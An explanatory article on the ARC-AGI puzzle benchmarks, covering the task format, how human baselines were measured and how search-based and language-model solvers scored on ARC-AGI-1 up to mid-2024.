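# The ARC-AGI puzzles: why AI trailed ordinary people from 2019 to 2024, and how it caught up

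## What do the puzzles ask, and what were they meant to measure?

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests for artificial intelligence. François Chollet, a Google researcher who had created the deep learning library Keras, released the first one in November 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. "AGI", for artificial general intelligence, was added later to distinguish it from other AI tests with similar names. The puzzles consist of small grids of coloured squares. A solver looks at a few examples of one grid turning into another, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, has maintained the tests since 2024.

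Most people can solve most of the original puzzles without any training. For five years computer programs mostly failed at them, even though the language models behind today's chatbots grew enormously in that time. Scores rose steeply from late 2024, and by December 2026 AI systems had also reached very high scores on two harder versions. The stall may have happened because the AI of those years lacked an ability that people have, or because researchers built and used it in ways that hid the ability. Which explanation fits better depends a good deal on what a solver has to do.

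### The format of a task

Each puzzle, or task, has a few demonstration pairs, each with an input grid and its output grid, followed by one or more test inputs with the output missing. The median task has three demonstration pairs, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). A grid is a rectangle from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 cells, and every cell has one of ten colours. Most grids are far smaller than the maximum. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) reported a median height of 9 cells and a median width of 10.

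The solver has to build the output grid from scratch, including choosing its height and width. An answer counts only if every cell matches, and a task with two test inputs counts only if both answers are right. The solver gets two attempts at each test input. Chollet's 2019 rules gave three, to allow for slightly ambiguous tasks and accidental errors. Even a 3 by 3 grid can be filled in a billion ways, so random guessing is hopeless.

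Computer files store the colours as the digits 0 to 9. The invented task below uses these digits, with 0 as the empty background, and is smaller and easier than most real ones.

```
          pair 1      pair 2      pair 3      test

input     2 0 0       0 0 0       5 0 0       0 7 3
          0 0 0       0 4 0       0 0 0       0 0 0
          0 0 0       0 0 0       1 0 0       9 2 0

output    0 0 0       0 0 0       0 0 0         ?
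          0 0 0       0 0 0       5 0 0
          2 0 0       0 4 0       1 0 0
```

Pair 1 fits at least two rules. Either the coloured cell fell to the bottom of the grid, or the whole grid flipped upside down. Pair 2 eliminates the flip. Flipping a 3 by 3 grid leaves the middle row in place, so the 4 would have stayed there. Instead it moved to the bottom, which fits the first rule.

In pair 3, the falling 5 comes to rest on top of the 1 and does not replace it, which shows what happens when a falling cell meets another. The pair also rules out sorting each column from the smallest digit to the largest, a rule that a computer program might well try but a person looking at colours never would. Sorting reproduces pairs 1 and 2 perfectly, but in pair 3 it would put the 5 underneath the 1. The digits are only names for colours, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* lets the user choose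 which colour goes with which number.

On the test input, then, the 7 drops onto the 2, the 3 drops to the floor, and the 9 and the 2 stay where they are:

```
0 0 0
0 7 0
9 2 3
```

A solver who let the 7 overwrite the 2 would get seven of the nine cells right and score zero. This strict scoring is better than partial credit, because someone who understood nothing and returned the test input unchanged would still match five of the nine cells.

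### What a solver needs to know already

Three pairs can't prove a rule. "Cells fall, unless the grid contains a 9, in which case nothing moves" also fits all three pairs above but gives a different answer on the test input. People don't consider this rule, or they reject it immediately, because they share a sense of which rules are natural. A machine needs a similar sense, and Chollet wanted to state explicitly how much of it the test assumes.

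Chollet's answer was Core Knowledge, a term from the work of the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. It covers concepts that children typically acquire before the age of four. The largest group concerns objects. Cells that touch or share a colour form an object, which still exists when something partly covers it and can bump into other objects. Core Knowledge also includes counting and comparing small numbers, up to about ten, and simple geometry such as lines, symmetry, rotation, and inside versus outside. Chollet added the idea of a goal, since some pairs look like the start and end of a purposeful action, though he thought solvers might manage without it. In one of his tasks, a diagonal line grows until it hits a red obstacle and rebounds. In another, the solver counts the shapes in the grid and picks the one that appears most often.

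No other knowledge should help, so no task involves words, historical facts or pictures of real things. This is meant to keep the test fair. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* points out that a puzzle in English would put any person or program that had read little English at a disadvantage. The result would then partly measure reading. Still, children pick up Core Knowledge as they grow up, while a program has it only if a developer writes it in or trains the program on data that contain it. The public training tasks exist partly to provide such data. Chollet acknowledged that psychologists had not settled what knowledge people are born with, and that his tasks might not capture it correctly.

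### Skill and intelligence

Relying only on Core Knowledge limits what a solver needs to know beforehand. Chollet also wanted to limit how much a solver could have practised, so he gave every task a different rule. Learning that cells fall in one task helps little with the next, which may require completing a symmetrical pattern.

The puzzles grew out of a complaint about how AI researchers measured progress. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. A generation earlier, researchers such as Allen Newell had expected that a program would need planning, learning and much of the rest of human thought to play at that level. Deep Blue won without these, by searching through moves. What its builders learned carried over to similar board games but little else.

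Chess skill is decent evidence of intelligence in a person, because nobody is born knowing chess and a person who can learn it can learn many other things. Chollet argued that a machine may get the same skill in other ways. Engineers can write their own understanding into the program, in which case the skill reflects their intelligence, or they can supply a vast amount of practice. In both cases, as he put it, developers "buy" skill. His example of practice was OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It handled a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters out of more than 100, and within days of its release to the public, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it. As an extreme case, he described a lookup table that stores situations and copies the action from the nearest one. With unlimited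 recorded play, such a table could master any video game, but it would be strange to call it intelligent.

So he proposed to measure something other than skill. In plain words, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew beforehand and how much experience it gets, on tasks that neither the system nor its makers saw coming. If two systems reach the same skill at a new task, the more intelligent one is the one that needed less prior knowledge and less practice to get there. (Chollet also gave the idea a mathematical form.)

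The puzzles are an attempt to put this into practice. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of whether solvers of ARC-AGI-1 really grasp the rules, treats the demonstration pairs as the experience and the rule that the solver infers from them as the new skill. Learning here refers to learning within a single task, from about three examples, not to months of training. Since every solver gets the same few pairs and, in theory, starts from the same Core Knowledge, the share of tasks solved can serve as a proxy for efficiency.

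On its own, an ARC-AGI-1 score is an imperfect measure of intelligence because it counts only right answers, and two systems with equal scores may have used very different amounts of computing or earlier training. The test also prevents useful practice only if its tasks differ enough from one another. Chollet made most of them by hand because, if one program had generated them all, a developer could have solved every task by working out that program. But with only 1,000 tasks, he expected some overlap, and he warned that someone might find a shortcut that needed no intelligence. He hoped public contests would quickly reveal any such shortcut. He also had not shown that a good score predicts success at anything outside the test.

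### Public, semi-private and private tasks

A test of novelty also needs secret tasks. Chollet published 800 of the 1,000 tasks, 400 for training and 400 for evaluation, and held back the rest. The public tasks are useful for developing a program but a poor way to judge it, because their solutions are on the open internet, where AI companies gather text to train their models. For contests, the organisers use a private set of 100 tasks and run the entries offline so that the tasks can't leak.

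Commercial models don't fit this arrangement because they run on their owners' computers. Testing one means sending the tasks to the company through its API, the channel that outside software uses to query a model. In mid-2024 the Foundation therefore introduced a semi-private set of another 100 hidden tasks for testing such models. ARC Prize requires the companies to agree not to keep any of the data, but it acknowledges in its testing policy that some could leak over time.

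Even the private set has leaked a little. The organisers reused the same 100 tasks in every contest from 2020 to 2024, and Chollet, Knoop and colleagues estimate in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that contestants received about 10,000 scores on them. A team learns from each score whether its last change helped on those tasks. Over thousands of scores, programs can become tuned to the quirks of the set without any contestant having seen the tasks.

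A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which set of tasks it came from. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that icecuber, the program that won the 2020 contest, scored 39% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1 and 17% on the semi-private set. On 100 tasks, chance would typically move a score near 17% by about four points in either direction, so an unlucky draw of tasks is not a plausible explanation for the gap. ARC Prize did not know the cause. The public tasks may be easier, or the program may fit them too closely because its author had them available while developing it.

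The gap between public and semi-private scores also varies, so there is no standard amount to subtract from a public score. On the same leaderboard, a method by Ryan Greenblatt, an engineer at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, scored 42% on the public set and 43% on the semi-private one. For ARC-AGI-2, the Foundation used tests on people to match the difficulty of the evaluation sets to within about one percentage point. In ARC-AGI-3, the public tasks are harder than the semi-private ones, the reverse of the usual pattern.

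### Base models and reasoning models

Many of the solvers on the leaderboards are language models, which come in two kinds. A base language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text from an enormous quantity of writing and answers without an extended reasoning phase. (The term is used loosely here to include chat models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o.) Given a task as rows of digits, it writes out the answer grid more or less straight away. The network itself doesn't change while it answers, and it does no extra work on harder puzzles. In a remark quoted in ARC Prize's guide, Chollet objects that such models are "basically frozen at inference time", meaning while they answer. That is a little strong, since the demonstration pairs do affect what the model writes.

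A reasoning model starts from the same sort of network, but its developers train it further to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In that text it can propose a rule, check it against the pairs, and try another if the first fails. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, credits OpenAI's o1 and o3 with first demonstrating this approach on ARC-AGI-1. The amount of reasoning varies widely. Chollet and colleagues describe one ARC-AGI-1 task that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens (words or fragments of words) of reasoning. Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons at greater length, used 138,000 tokens on the same task.

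The series has had three versions so far:

- November 2019: ARC-AGI-1, the original grid puzzles.
- March 2025: ARC-AGI-2, harder grid puzzles in the same format.
- March 2026: ARC-AGI-3, interactive, game-like environments that come without instructions.

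## How well do ordinary people solve the puzzles?

People's measured scores on the puzzles range from about 40% to 100%. The score depends on who attempted which tasks, how many tries they had, and whether the researchers averaged or pooled the results. So a program that scored 40% on ARC-AGI-1 was somewhat behind people by one measure and very far behind by another.

### Individual scores on ARC-AGI-1

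The highest individual scores come from the smallest test. Chollet and colleagues report that two people attempted the 100 private tasks, which decided the contests, and scored 97% and 98%, solving every task between them. But with only two people, and no details about them, these scores can show only what a capable and willing person can do.

Johnson, Vong and colleagues at New York University ran the first study of more typical solvers, reported in *Fast and flexible* (2021). They recruited 95 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each person got $7.50, with a possible $1 bonus, for trying 10 of 40 tasks from the public training set. They had three attempts at each task and learned after each attempt whether it was right. On average, 83.8% of the people who tried a task solved it, though only 38.1% solved the hardest one. The most common individual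 score was 10 out of 10.

The 40 tasks were probably fairly easy. Johnson and colleagues left out tasks with more than one test input or with outputs larger than 15 by 15 cells. The program that won the 2020 contest, icecuber, solved 57.5% of the 40 but only about 20% of the private tasks, though its developer could use the training tasks while writing it.

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study, covered all 800 public tasks. It recruited 1,729 Mechanical Turk workers and gave most of them five random tasks each, for $10 and a possible $1 bonus. About ten to twelve people tried each task, with no time limit. The average score with three attempts was 76.2% on the training tasks and 64.2% on the evaluation tasks. With two attempts, the number the contests now allow, the averages fall to 72.6% and 60.2%.

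Individual scores varied a lot. About a third of the people in the evaluation experiment solved every task they tried, and a sixth solved none. A quarter of the participants quit before finishing. Counting the tasks they left undone as failures would lower the three-attempt average to 55.9%, and counting them as solved would raise it to 68.9%.

The averages reflect how paid online workers typically do at that rate of pay, and LeGris and colleagues warn against reading them as a limit on human ability. Better pay or a different group of people could change the averages. As evidence of what people can do in principle, the researchers point out that 790 of the 800 tasks were each solved by at least one person.

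Some people understand a puzzle's rule but still fail it by accident, since one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. On *ARCANA* (2026), a separate set of abstract puzzles, people averaged 59% under strict marking and 70% when the researchers forgave typos, so about a quarter of the failures were typos. The share may well differ on ARC-AGI-1, but its marking is just as strict.

The gap between AI and people depends heavily on which human score is used. Greenblatt's method scored 42% on the public evaluation set in 2024, 18 points below the average worker with two attempts. For 97.8% of the same tasks, at least one worker found the solution in two attempts, and the method was 56 points below that figure.

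### How people's errors differ from machines' errors

Wrong answers can give some idea of how a solver was thinking. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a task in which red and yellow objects must line up with a blue one. People who got it wrong mostly drew the right shapes in the right colours but misplaced them in one direction. The contest program also got the colours right, but it stretched some shapes badly and made one appear to wrap around the edge of the grid. The people had missed the rule but still treated the shapes as solid objects, an idea that is part of Core Knowledge. This is only one task, however, and the program was an old-fashioned search limited to the operations its author had written.

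Language models' mistakes were in some ways less obviously strange than people's. LeGris and colleagues looked at Greenblatt's method, in which GPT-4o writes programs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the output grid directly. On the evaluation tasks, 26.5% of people's wrong answers had the wrong height or width, compared with 8.3% for GPT-4o and 10.3% for Claude. People were also more likely to submit a copy of a grid that was already on the screen.

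When wrong answers had the right grid size, about 19% of their cells were wrong on average, both for people and for the two systems. But people and machines often made different mistakes, and their wrong answers differed in about 25% of the cells. LeGris and colleagues conclude that the machines weren't solving the tasks the way people do. That may be right, but the 25% is hard to interpret without the same figure for pairs of people, who may differ just as much.

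People also gained more from a second attempt. Their average score on the evaluation tasks rose from 47.8% to 60.2%, a relative gain of about a quarter, compared with 7% and 9% for the two systems. LeGris and colleagues take this as evidence that people are better at correcting themselves. But the comparison isn't quite even, because people knew their first answer was wrong before they tried again, whereas Greenblatt's method chose its top answers together by a vote among its programs.

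### The study behind ARC-AGI-2

The ARC Prize Foundation had no human scores of its own for the hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-1, apart from those of the two early testers. Chollet and colleagues list this among the weaknesses they wanted to fix with ARC-AGI-2. Between November 2024 and May 2025, they had 407 members of the public try candidate tasks on computers in a conference room. Participants were paid $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved.

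The pool contained 1,417 candidate tasks with 1,848 test inputs. The average participant tried about 33 test inputs, and about nine or ten people tried each task. Participants solved 62% of what they attempted, including many tasks left out of the final test. Occupation, programming experience and self-rated skill at maths or puzzles were not clearly related to the results. ARC Prize (2025) calculated a human cost of $17 per task from the fees, and thought $2 to $5 was achievable.

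The newer tasks take more thought, but how much more is uncertain. *ARC-AGI-3* gives average solving times of about 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1 and 300 seconds for ARC-AGI-2, but the recorded times don't support a tenfold difference. In the Foundation's own study of ARC-AGI-2, people took a median of 2.3 minutes per test input and an average of 2.7 minutes per completed task, about half the 300 seconds. Johnson and colleagues' participants needed about three minutes for an ARC-AGI-1 task, including the time to draw the answer. LeGris and colleagues tried to count only thinking time and still got more than a minute. Because these studies used different people and different software, comparing their times doesn't give a reliable ratio either.

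### Average testers and the human panel

ARC Prize publishes two kinds of human score for ARC-AGI-2. The average tester is the mean score of individual people. The human panel is the share of tasks that at least two of the people who tried them solved, and it stands at 100%. Both can be true at once. Suppose that four people try the same four tasks and each solves two:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Score |
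|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | solved | solved | – | – | 50% |
| Person B | – | solved | solved | – | 50% |
| Person C | – | – | solved | solved | 50% |
| Person D | solved | – | – | solved | 50% |
| Number of solvers | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | |

The average tester scores 50% and the panel scores 100%.

With more people per task, this happens without such a neat arrangement. Suppose ten people try every task and each has an even chance of solving it, independently of the others. Of the 1,024 equally likely patterns of success and failure, only 11 have fewer than two solvers (one has none and ten have exactly one), so the panel scores about 99%. The Foundation then dropped the tasks that fewer than two people had solved, which brings the score to exactly 100%.

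So the 100% is a pooled score, not the score of any one person or fixed team. The testers were members of the public, and different people tried different tasks, although The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that "a panel of 10 experts" had reached 100%. Pooling also raises the scores of machines. Chollet and colleagues note that the best program in the 2020 contest solved 20% of the private tasks, while all the teams combined solved 49%.

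The average tester's score is harder to pin down, and three figures are in circulation:

- 66% comes from the technical paper. In its first version, Chollet and colleagues wrote that the average test-taker solved 66% of the tasks they attempted, and a later revision applies the figure to test inputs. It seems to include tasks from the public training set, where the Foundation put those that most people found easy.
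- 60% comes from ARC Prize's launch announcement in March 2025, which assigns it to the semi-private set but doesn't show the calculation. The last test session took place after that.
- 53% comes from *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a December 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong. It rests on a chart showing that an average of about 4.8 people solved each semi-private task. Dividing by nine testers gives 53%, which the essay treats as an upper limit, since some tasks had ten testers. Dividing by ten would give 48%.

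The lower two figures are more useful for comparing people with commercial models because they are for the semi-private set. Patient people would probably score higher than either, because the study counted any task viewed for more than five seconds as an attempt, and paying $5 per solution in a fixed 90 minutes gave participants a reason to skip hard tasks.

The scores in ARC Prize's launch announcement are also hard to compare across the two versions. The announcement lists the average tester at 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1 and 60% on ARC-AGI-2, with a note that all scores allow two attempts. But 64.2% is LeGris and colleagues' average after three attempts. Their average after two was 60.2%, almost the same as on ARC-AGI-2. The announcement's 98% panel score for ARC-AGI-1 may also be mislabeled. It is meant to count puzzles solved by at least two people, but the closest figure in LeGris and colleagues'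 data, 97.8%, counts those solved by at least one.

### Does the two-person rule make the test too hard?

Critics of the panel object that requiring only two solvers out of nine or ten is a lenient standard, since a task can pass even if about 80% of the people who tried it failed. Even harder tasks can pass by luck. If only one person in ten can solve a certain type of task, about 26% of such tasks will still be solved by at least two of ten testers and get into the test. ARC-AGI-2 therefore probably contains some tasks that most people would fail, although its designers describe their aim as "easy for humans, hard for AI".

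The initial screening was even looser, because a tester who solved just one of a task's two test inputs counted as one of the two solvers it needed, while an AI system has to get both right. Chollet and colleagues later added a check in which two people completed every task in the evaluation sets.

The Foundation adopted the rule mainly to make sure that people could solve each task. If nobody can solve a task, it may be broken, and a machine's failure on it means little. When two people independently draw the same grid, that is good evidence that the examples lead to a definite answer. ARC Prize gave the testers two attempts because AI systems get two, and because some tasks are deliberately ambiguous and need a second guess.

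These are good reasons to use a panel to choose tasks, but they don't make 100% the right standard for comparing one AI system with one person. A system that scored 60% on the semi-private tasks would match or beat the average tester.

### What "humans solve 100%" means for ARC-AGI-3

The Foundation kept the two-person rule for ARC-AGI-3's interactive environments, each of which has several levels. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 people at a testing centre in San Francisco, while *ARC-AGI-3* gives 486 participants across 414 candidate environments. Participants received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each environment they solved, and got through about nine environments on average.

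Each participant had one attempt of up to 30 minutes at an environment they had never seen before. They could restart a level, but the environment counted as solved only if they finished every level. About ten people tried each candidate environment, and the designers revised or dropped any that fewer than two of them solved. "Humans solve 100%" means that at least two people solved each of the 135 final environments.

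The individual results are much lower. ARC Prize released records of 342 plays of the 25 public environments, and players completed every level in 145 of those plays (42%). All ten players finished the easiest environment, but only 2 of 14 finished the hardest. In 15 of the 25, most players failed. The rate may differ on the 110 hidden environments.

Many of the people who failed still learned a good deal. In the environment that only 2 of 14 people finished, the ten best players all completed at least six of the nine levels. The 42% would probably be lower if the Foundation had counted people who rushed through the games with little effort and sessions of 30 moves or fewer.

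In *momom2's Shortform*, the LessWrong user momom2 called the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had chosen their measure to produce the result. From the published charts, momom2 roughly estimated that the average person would score between 40% and 80%. The objection to the 100% is fair, since the selection rule guarantees it, but the Foundation states the rule openly. The gap at launch didn't depend on that rule, because the leading models of March 2026 scored below 1%, far behind even the average player. However, the models' score also depended on how many moves they used compared with a median human player.

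### Human scores by version

| Version | Who | Tasks | Solved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Two individual testers | 100 private | 97% and 98% | Chollet and colleagues |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Average online worker, three attempts | 40 selected training | 83.8% | Johnson and colleagues |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Average online worker, two attempts | 400 training | 72.6% | LeGris and colleagues |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Average online worker, two attempts | 400 public evaluation | 60.2% | LeGris and colleagues |
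| ARC-AGI-1 | At least one of about ten workers, two attempts | 400 public evaluation | 97.8% | LeGris and colleagues |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Average tester, estimated from a chart | 120 semi-private | 53% | *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Average tester | 120 semi-private | 60% | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Average tester | Final collection, probably with easier training tasks | 66% | Chollet and colleagues |
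| ARC-AGI-2 | Panel: at least two solvers, two attempts | All evaluation sets | 100% | Chollet and colleagues |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Average player, first attempt | 25 public environments | 42% | Calculated from ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Panel: at least two solvers, first attempt | All 135 environments | 100% | ARC Prize |

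## What did programs score from 2019 to mid-2024?

In 2020 the best program solved about a fifth of the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks. By early 2024 the record had risen to only about a third, while the average online worker solved 60% of the public evaluation tasks, which are probably somewhat easier than the private ones. For most of those years the leading programs tried millions of simple procedures on each puzzle and kept the ones that fitted the demonstrations, without learning anything from data.

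### The record on the private tasks

The first contest ran for three months on Kaggle, a website that hosts programming competitions, and ended in May 2020. Johan Sokrates Wind won it under the name icecuber, with a score that Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024), in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, give as 20.6%. (A set of 100 tasks shouldn't produce a decimal. The contest probably marked each test input separately, and 21 right out of 102 would give 20.6%.)

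Lab42, a Swiss research lab, held two more contests, the ARCathons of 2022 and 2023. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the Foundation's report on the next contest, charts the record rising to 28.5%, 31.4% and then 34.3%, before the 2024 entrants raised it to 55.5%. Its text gives the record as 33% at the end of 2023. Before the 2024 contest, then, the record had risen by about 14 percentage points in almost four years. Some of that gain may have come from tuning programs to the private tasks, which every contest reused.

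*ARC-AGI-3* describes Wind's kind of search as the dominant approach for the three years after 2020. Machine learning made little progress at first. One 2020 contestant trained decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions, to predict where to crop a grid, and solved 7% of the private tasks, according to Bober-Irizar and Banerjee. Neural networks became competitive only near the end of the period. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) describes a network that did extra work on each puzzle before answering, which helped its team take first place in the 2023 ARCathon.

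### How the 2020 winner worked

Wind used program synthesis, which means searching for a short program that turns every demonstration input into its output, then running that program on the test input. The invented task with the falling cells can illustrate this. A small library could contain eleven operations: one flips the grid upside down, one drops every coloured cell as far as it will go, and nine each erase one of the colours from 1 to 9. This gives 11 one-step programs and 121 two-step programs.

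The computer runs all 132 programs on the demonstration inputs and compares the results with the outputs. Flipping fails on pair 2. Dropping fits all three pairs, and so do 11 of the two-step programs. One of these drops the cells twice, and the second drop changes nothing. The other ten combine dropping with erasing colour 3, 6, 7, 8 or 9, in either order. Erasing these colours doesn't affect the results because none of them appears in the demonstrations.

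On the test input, which contains a 3, a 7 and a 9, six of the 12 surviving programs give the right grid and the other six delete a cell that should be there. All 12 fit the demonstrations, so the computer needs another way to choose among them. Picking the shortest program works here because the plain drop is the only one with a single step.

Wind's real library was much larger. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee count 42 functions, such as cropping a grid, recolouring it or filling the inside of an object. Many come in several versions (erasing a colour has one for each of the ten colours), which makes 142 operations in all. Each operation takes one grid and returns one grid, and the search chained up to four of them.

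The program applied each operation to all of a task's inputs, including the test input, and stored the resulting grids, which made duplicates easy to spot. For example, rotating a grid by 180 degrees twice gives back the original, so the program didn't need to extend that chain of operations. Whenever a stored result matched every demonstration output, the program already had its answer to the test in memory.

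Often no stored grid matched the output exactly, so the program tried to combine several. It started with the grid that best matched the output's cells, then laid others over it to match the remaining cells, treating the background as transparent. If one chain produced the shapes and another produced their borders, stacking the two results could give the full answer without a longer chain that did both. Finally, the program ranked its candidates by simplicity and submitted the top three, as many as the 2020 rules allowed.

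The choice of operations mattered as much as the search. *Graphs, Constraints, and Search for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Xu, Khalil and Sanner, 2022) reports that Wind first solved 200 tasks by hand and built his library of operations from the solutions. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee mention 100 tasks from the public evaluation set, which may be half of those 200. *Formal Fields* (2020), drawing on what Wind posted on Kaggle, adds that he also tried to guess which ideas the hidden tasks would need.

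This helps explain why icecuber did so much better on the public evaluation tasks than on hidden ones. A person had done much of the abstraction before the search began, which makes it a clear example of what Chollet meant by developers buying skill. Wind seems to have agreed. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), which tested the top two programs of 2020 on new puzzles, quotes him as saying, "Unfortunately, I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI". The runner-up also searched over a fixed set of hand-written operations.

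### Why the search couldn't go deeper

With 142 operations, there are 142⁴, or about 407 million, possible chains of four. That is manageable, especially since many chains give the same grids. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee put the number of distinct results in memory at up to ten million per task. A fifth step raises the number of chains to about 58 billion, and a sixth raises it to more than 8 trillion.

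Xu and colleagues timed icecuber on tasks about moving objects. On the ones it solved, it stored 2.2 million results and took 62 seconds on average. If a fifth step made that 142 times slower, each task would take about two and a half hours, and a set of 100 would take ten days. Removing duplicates would reduce the time, but the program would also run out of memory. Faster computers help little with this sort of growth, because even one ten times as fast couldn't search one step further in the same time.

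A deeper search also finds more programs that fit the demonstrations by accident, like the ones that erase colour 9. This was already a problem at four steps. Of the 31 object-movement tasks, icecuber found a program that fitted the demonstrations for 21 but got the test right for only 15.

Searching longer chains also can't make up for an operation that the library can't express. Without the drop, the toy library has only flips and erasures, and no chain of them, however long, can move the 4 in pair 2 from the middle row to the bottom. Adding operations can fix this, but doubling the library multiplies the number of four-step chains by 16. An ordinary programming language such as Python can express a solution to every task, but Bober-Irizar and Banerjee point out that a computer listing Python programs at random would have essentially no chance of reaching one.

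### Languages built for the puzzles

Much of the work after 2020 therefore went into better libraries. Programmers call such a library a domain-specific language, a small programming language for one type of problem. A well-known example is Michael Hodel's ARC-DSL. *ARC Prize 2024* lists it among the field's shared tools, along with RE-ARC, which generates new examples of the public training tasks.

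Bober-Irizar and Banerjee built their own language, PeARL, with 77 basic operations. It distinguishes grids from colours, positions and counts, so the search skips meaningless steps such as rotating a number. The output of one operation can also be the input to another. For example, a short PeARL program can find the most common colour in a grid and then keep only that colour, whatever it is.

They searched PeARL with DreamCoder, an existing system that tries more likely programs first and trains a small neural network to predict which operations a task will need. DreamCoder could sometimes make up for operations missing from the language. For example, PeARL has no operation for finding an object's outer edge, so DreamCoder drew a border around the object, drew a second border around the first, and kept the part of the second that overlapped the object.

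The network cut the number of programs tried before finding a solution by a factor of about ten. That is a large saving, but in a language of this size it probably extends the search by less than one extra program step. After trying 3.1 billion programs, DreamCoder had solved 70 of the 400 public training tasks and 18 of the 400 public evaluation tasks. Icecuber solved 209 and 160 in the same comparison, although the second figure overstates its ability.

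Xu and colleagues' program, ARGA, reduced the search in a different way. It converts the grid into a network of objects and works out constraints from the demonstrations, so it can reject whole groups of programs without running them. On object tasks, it examined about a thousandth as many possibilities as icecuber but was slightly less accurate on most types. Its language covered only some kinds of task, however. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee found that ARGA solved 49 training tasks and 10 evaluation tasks in the full public sets.

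*MADIL* (Ferré, 2025) uses compression to guide its search. A good explanation of a task makes the task shorter to write down, because "coloured cells fall" takes less space than listing every cell of every output. The search keeps each change that shortens the description, so it can reach long programs without trying all the shorter ones. Of MADIL's 57 correct solutions on the public evaluation set, only 4 had four parts or fewer, and Ferré calculates that blind search would have needed to reach depths of up to 46.

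Even so, icecuber got about twice as many of those tasks right. The depths aren't really comparable, since one of Wind's operations may do what would take many of MADIL's smaller parts. But the result suggests that a person's choice of large, useful operations helped more than a cleverer way of combining small ones.

### Language models that answered directly

Over the same period, language models went from a curiosity to a product that millions of people used, but a 2020 program that ran on ordinary processors still beat them easily on these puzzles.

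Bober-Irizar and Banerjee wrote the grids as digits and asked several models for the missing output. They allowed three attempts per task, using rotated and mirrored versions, because a model that reads row by row may miss a pattern that runs down the columns. The extra attempts roughly doubled the scores on the public evaluation set. GPT-4 solved 15 of the 400 tasks on its first attempt and 32 within three. The figures for GPT-3 and for GPT-4o, the newest of the four models, come from *ARC Prize 2024*.

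| Solver | 400 public training tasks | 400 public evaluation tasks | 100 semi-private tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | – | 0% | – |
| GPT-3.5, three attempts | 10% | 3% | – |
| GPT-4, three attempts | 21% | 8% | – |
| GPT-4o | – | 9% | 5% |
| icecuber | 52% | 40% | 17% |

The semi-private column gives the fairest comparison, since neither Wind nor OpenAI had those tasks to work from. Icecuber solved more than three times as many of them as the much larger GPT-4o did when answering directly. But Greenblatt's method, in which GPT-4o writes programs, reached 43% on the same tasks, so the models' low scores depended partly on how people used them.

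### What the solvers could do together

The language models' one advantage was that they failed on different tasks from the search programs. GPT-4 solved only 37% of the training tasks that DreamCoder solved. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee combined the two systems' answers by voting, which solved 129 training tasks, compared with 85 for GPT-4 alone and 70 for DreamCoder alone.

Adding icecuber brought the total to 228, or 57%, compared with 209 for icecuber alone. On the harder evaluation tasks, the three together solved 161, just one more than the 160 icecuber solved alone. Combining solvers helps only when the weaker ones solve tasks that the strongest can't, and DreamCoder solved just four training tasks that icecuber missed.

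Together, the 2020 entries solved 49% of the private tasks, because hundreds of separate teams produced much more varied programs. Most of the successful entries used some form of brute-force search. From the 49% figure, Chollet and colleagues conclude that programs may be able to solve nearly half of the private tasks by substituting computing power for reasoning.

*ARC Prize 2024* goes further and calls 49% "technically achievable" with basic brute-force search as early as 2020. That somewhat overstates what was possible. Each team had written its own library, so a single program would have had to run all their searches within the contest's limits and then pick out the right answer in three guesses. But the claim is close, because the paper also reports that a later brute-force entry reached 40%.

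This is a serious problem for the quality of the test, since the score counts only right answers. Every score up to mid-2024 was below 49%, so none could show by itself that a program had got beyond what search and hand-written operations could do. The rise from 20% to 34% may have been largely single programs catching up with what the 2020 programs had already solved between them.

No program solved the other half of the tasks in 2020, so the test was still somewhat useful as a measure. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* expresses doubt that this kind of search would ever approach human scores, even with far more operations. The designers of ARC-AGI-2 removed or reworked tasks that brute force could solve, and icecuber's score fell to 1.6% on the semi-private set. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) presents the early solvers as examples of how search can make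 up for weak learned knowledge, at least on some tasks.

### Symbolic search in 2026

The approach has improved since then. Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built AlexNot, which contains no neural network. Like MADIL, it looks for the program that best compresses the task. It evolves candidate programs by changing them and keeping the better ones, and hand-written detectors for Core Knowledge patterns guide the search.

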